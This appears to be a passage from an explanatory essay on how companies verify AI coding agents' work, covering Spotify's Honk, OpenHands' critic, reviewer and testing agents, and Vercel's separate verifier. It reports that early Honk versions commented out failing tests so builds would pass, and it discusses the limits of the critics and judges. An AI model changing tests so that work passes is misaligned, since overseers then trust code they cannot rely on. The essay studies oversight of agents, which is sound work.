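The veto figures from December 2025 can't explain a rise that large. Suppose 60 of 200 changes are good, a success rate of 30%. If the judge vetoes 50 bad changes and the agent fixes half of them, Honk opens 175 pull requests, of which 85 are good, or 49%. Either the judge vetoed far more changes early on, or other improvements produced much of the rise.

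Honk now opens a pull request only after its change has passed Spotify's continuous integration system, the servers that build and test code automatically. This gives trustworthy evidence of what ran, but the agent can still change the tests, and early versions commented out failing ones to make the build pass. Without the judge, Spotify depends on prompts and human reviewers to prevent this. Spotify's *Coding Is No Longer the Constraint* reports a 76% increase in pull requests, which keeps reviewers busy, and the company merges changes it considers safe without review.

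Automatic checks also need tests to run. A later part of Spotify's *Background Coding Agents* describes 240 automated pull requests to move data pipelines to new datasets. Most of the projects had no unit tests that ran during the build, so Honk could not verify its work, and the teams that owned the pipelines tested the changes by hand. Where a change needed human judgement, Honk was instructed to leave the code alone and add a comment linking to a guide.

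### OpenHands' layered checks

OpenHands, which develops an open-source coding agent, uses several judges. The first is a small critic model that reads the record of the agent's work and estimates the chance that it succeeded, usually within about a second. Wang and Smith write in *The Verification Stack* that a low score can stop the run or make the agent try again.

In *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested the critic on real sessions, counting work as successful if the agent's code survived into the final merged change. This is only a rough measure of correctness, because people sometimes keep faulty code and discard good code. Given one piece of work that survived and one that didn't, the critic ranked the surviving one higher 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

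The critic did little to separate work that survived from work that didn't. It approved 87% of the work that survived, but the published figures imply that it also approved about two-thirds of the rest. About 60% of the work it approved survived, compared with roughly 54% of all the work in the test. It scored the other 13% of the surviving work too low to pass, so with automatic retries the agent would have redone code that people went on to keep. The study did not test how often such a retry makes the code worse.

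The critic was more useful for choosing among several attempts. The test used 148 SWE-bench Verified tasks that agents had solved in some attempts and failed in others. Picking the highest-scoring of eight attempts solved 73.8% of them, compared with 57.9% for a random choice. A bad choice can discard a correct attempt, but it doesn't change any code.

Critics trained only on benchmark tasks scored 45.6%, worse than a random choice, and did no better than guessing on real sessions. Wang and colleagues recommend using a critic as one of several signals of quality.

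Two more agents check each pull request. A code reviewer posts comments on the change and refers high-risk changes to a person. A testing agent installs the software and uses it as a customer would, for example by opening a browser or sending web requests. According to OpenHands' documentation, this agent leaves the existing test suite to the continuous integration system and reports its own commands, outputs and screenshots. If several approaches fail, it reports what it could not verify.

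Wang and Smith report that the code reviewer published over 1,000 reviews in six months on one of OpenHands' own projects, where the average time to merge a change fell by 58%. They had no comparison group, and the project more than doubled in size over the same period, so other changes may have contributed to the drop.

Wang and Smith measured the quality of the comments by using a language model to check how many of the reviewer's suggestions ended up in the merged code. By this measure, a suggestion that broke working code counts as a success if people merged the result. A pull request on which the reviewer made no suggestions gets a perfect score.

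The measure would be even less informative if an agent applied the suggestions automatically. OpenHands offers such a feature, in which the agent fixes whatever the checks flag and repeats until everything passes. Both good and bad suggestions could then end up in the code, and a person might see only the final version.

Wang and Smith also report that test coverage rose by nearly 25% and that automated tools found fewer security problems and less needless complexity. These improvements are useful, but they don't show whether the program still did what its users needed after each review.

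### Vercel's fresh checkout

Vercel's *Give the Branch a Fresh Reviewer*, a lesson in the web-hosting company's course on building coding agents, gives the verifier its own sandbox. The verifier receives the original bug report, the approved specification, the acceptance criteria and the builder's evidence, but not the builder's private reasoning. It downloads the submitted code, reads the changes and reruns the relevant checks that need the fewest resources. The verifier can use the builder's evidence to decide where to look, but it must still rerun those checks.

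A fresh copy could reveal the undeclared library in the upload example, but not what is installed on the company's server. The verifier is not allowed to edit files, and its separate sandbox keeps tests from accidentally changing the submitted code.

Rerunning the builder's tests doesn't show what they leave out, so Vercel also requires the verifier to judge each acceptance criterion separately and give evidence. In one exercise, students change a test so that it no longer covers text in capital letters, the subject of the bug report. The verifier should then request changes, even though the builder's test command succeeds.

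The verifier can approve the work, request specific fixes or reject the whole approach. For each criterion, it can record only a pass or a fail, not that it was unable to check. After two rounds of revision, a person takes over. This limits how often a mistaken objection can make the builder change working code, but one round was enough to break the Django patch. Vercel presents this as teaching material and reports no results.
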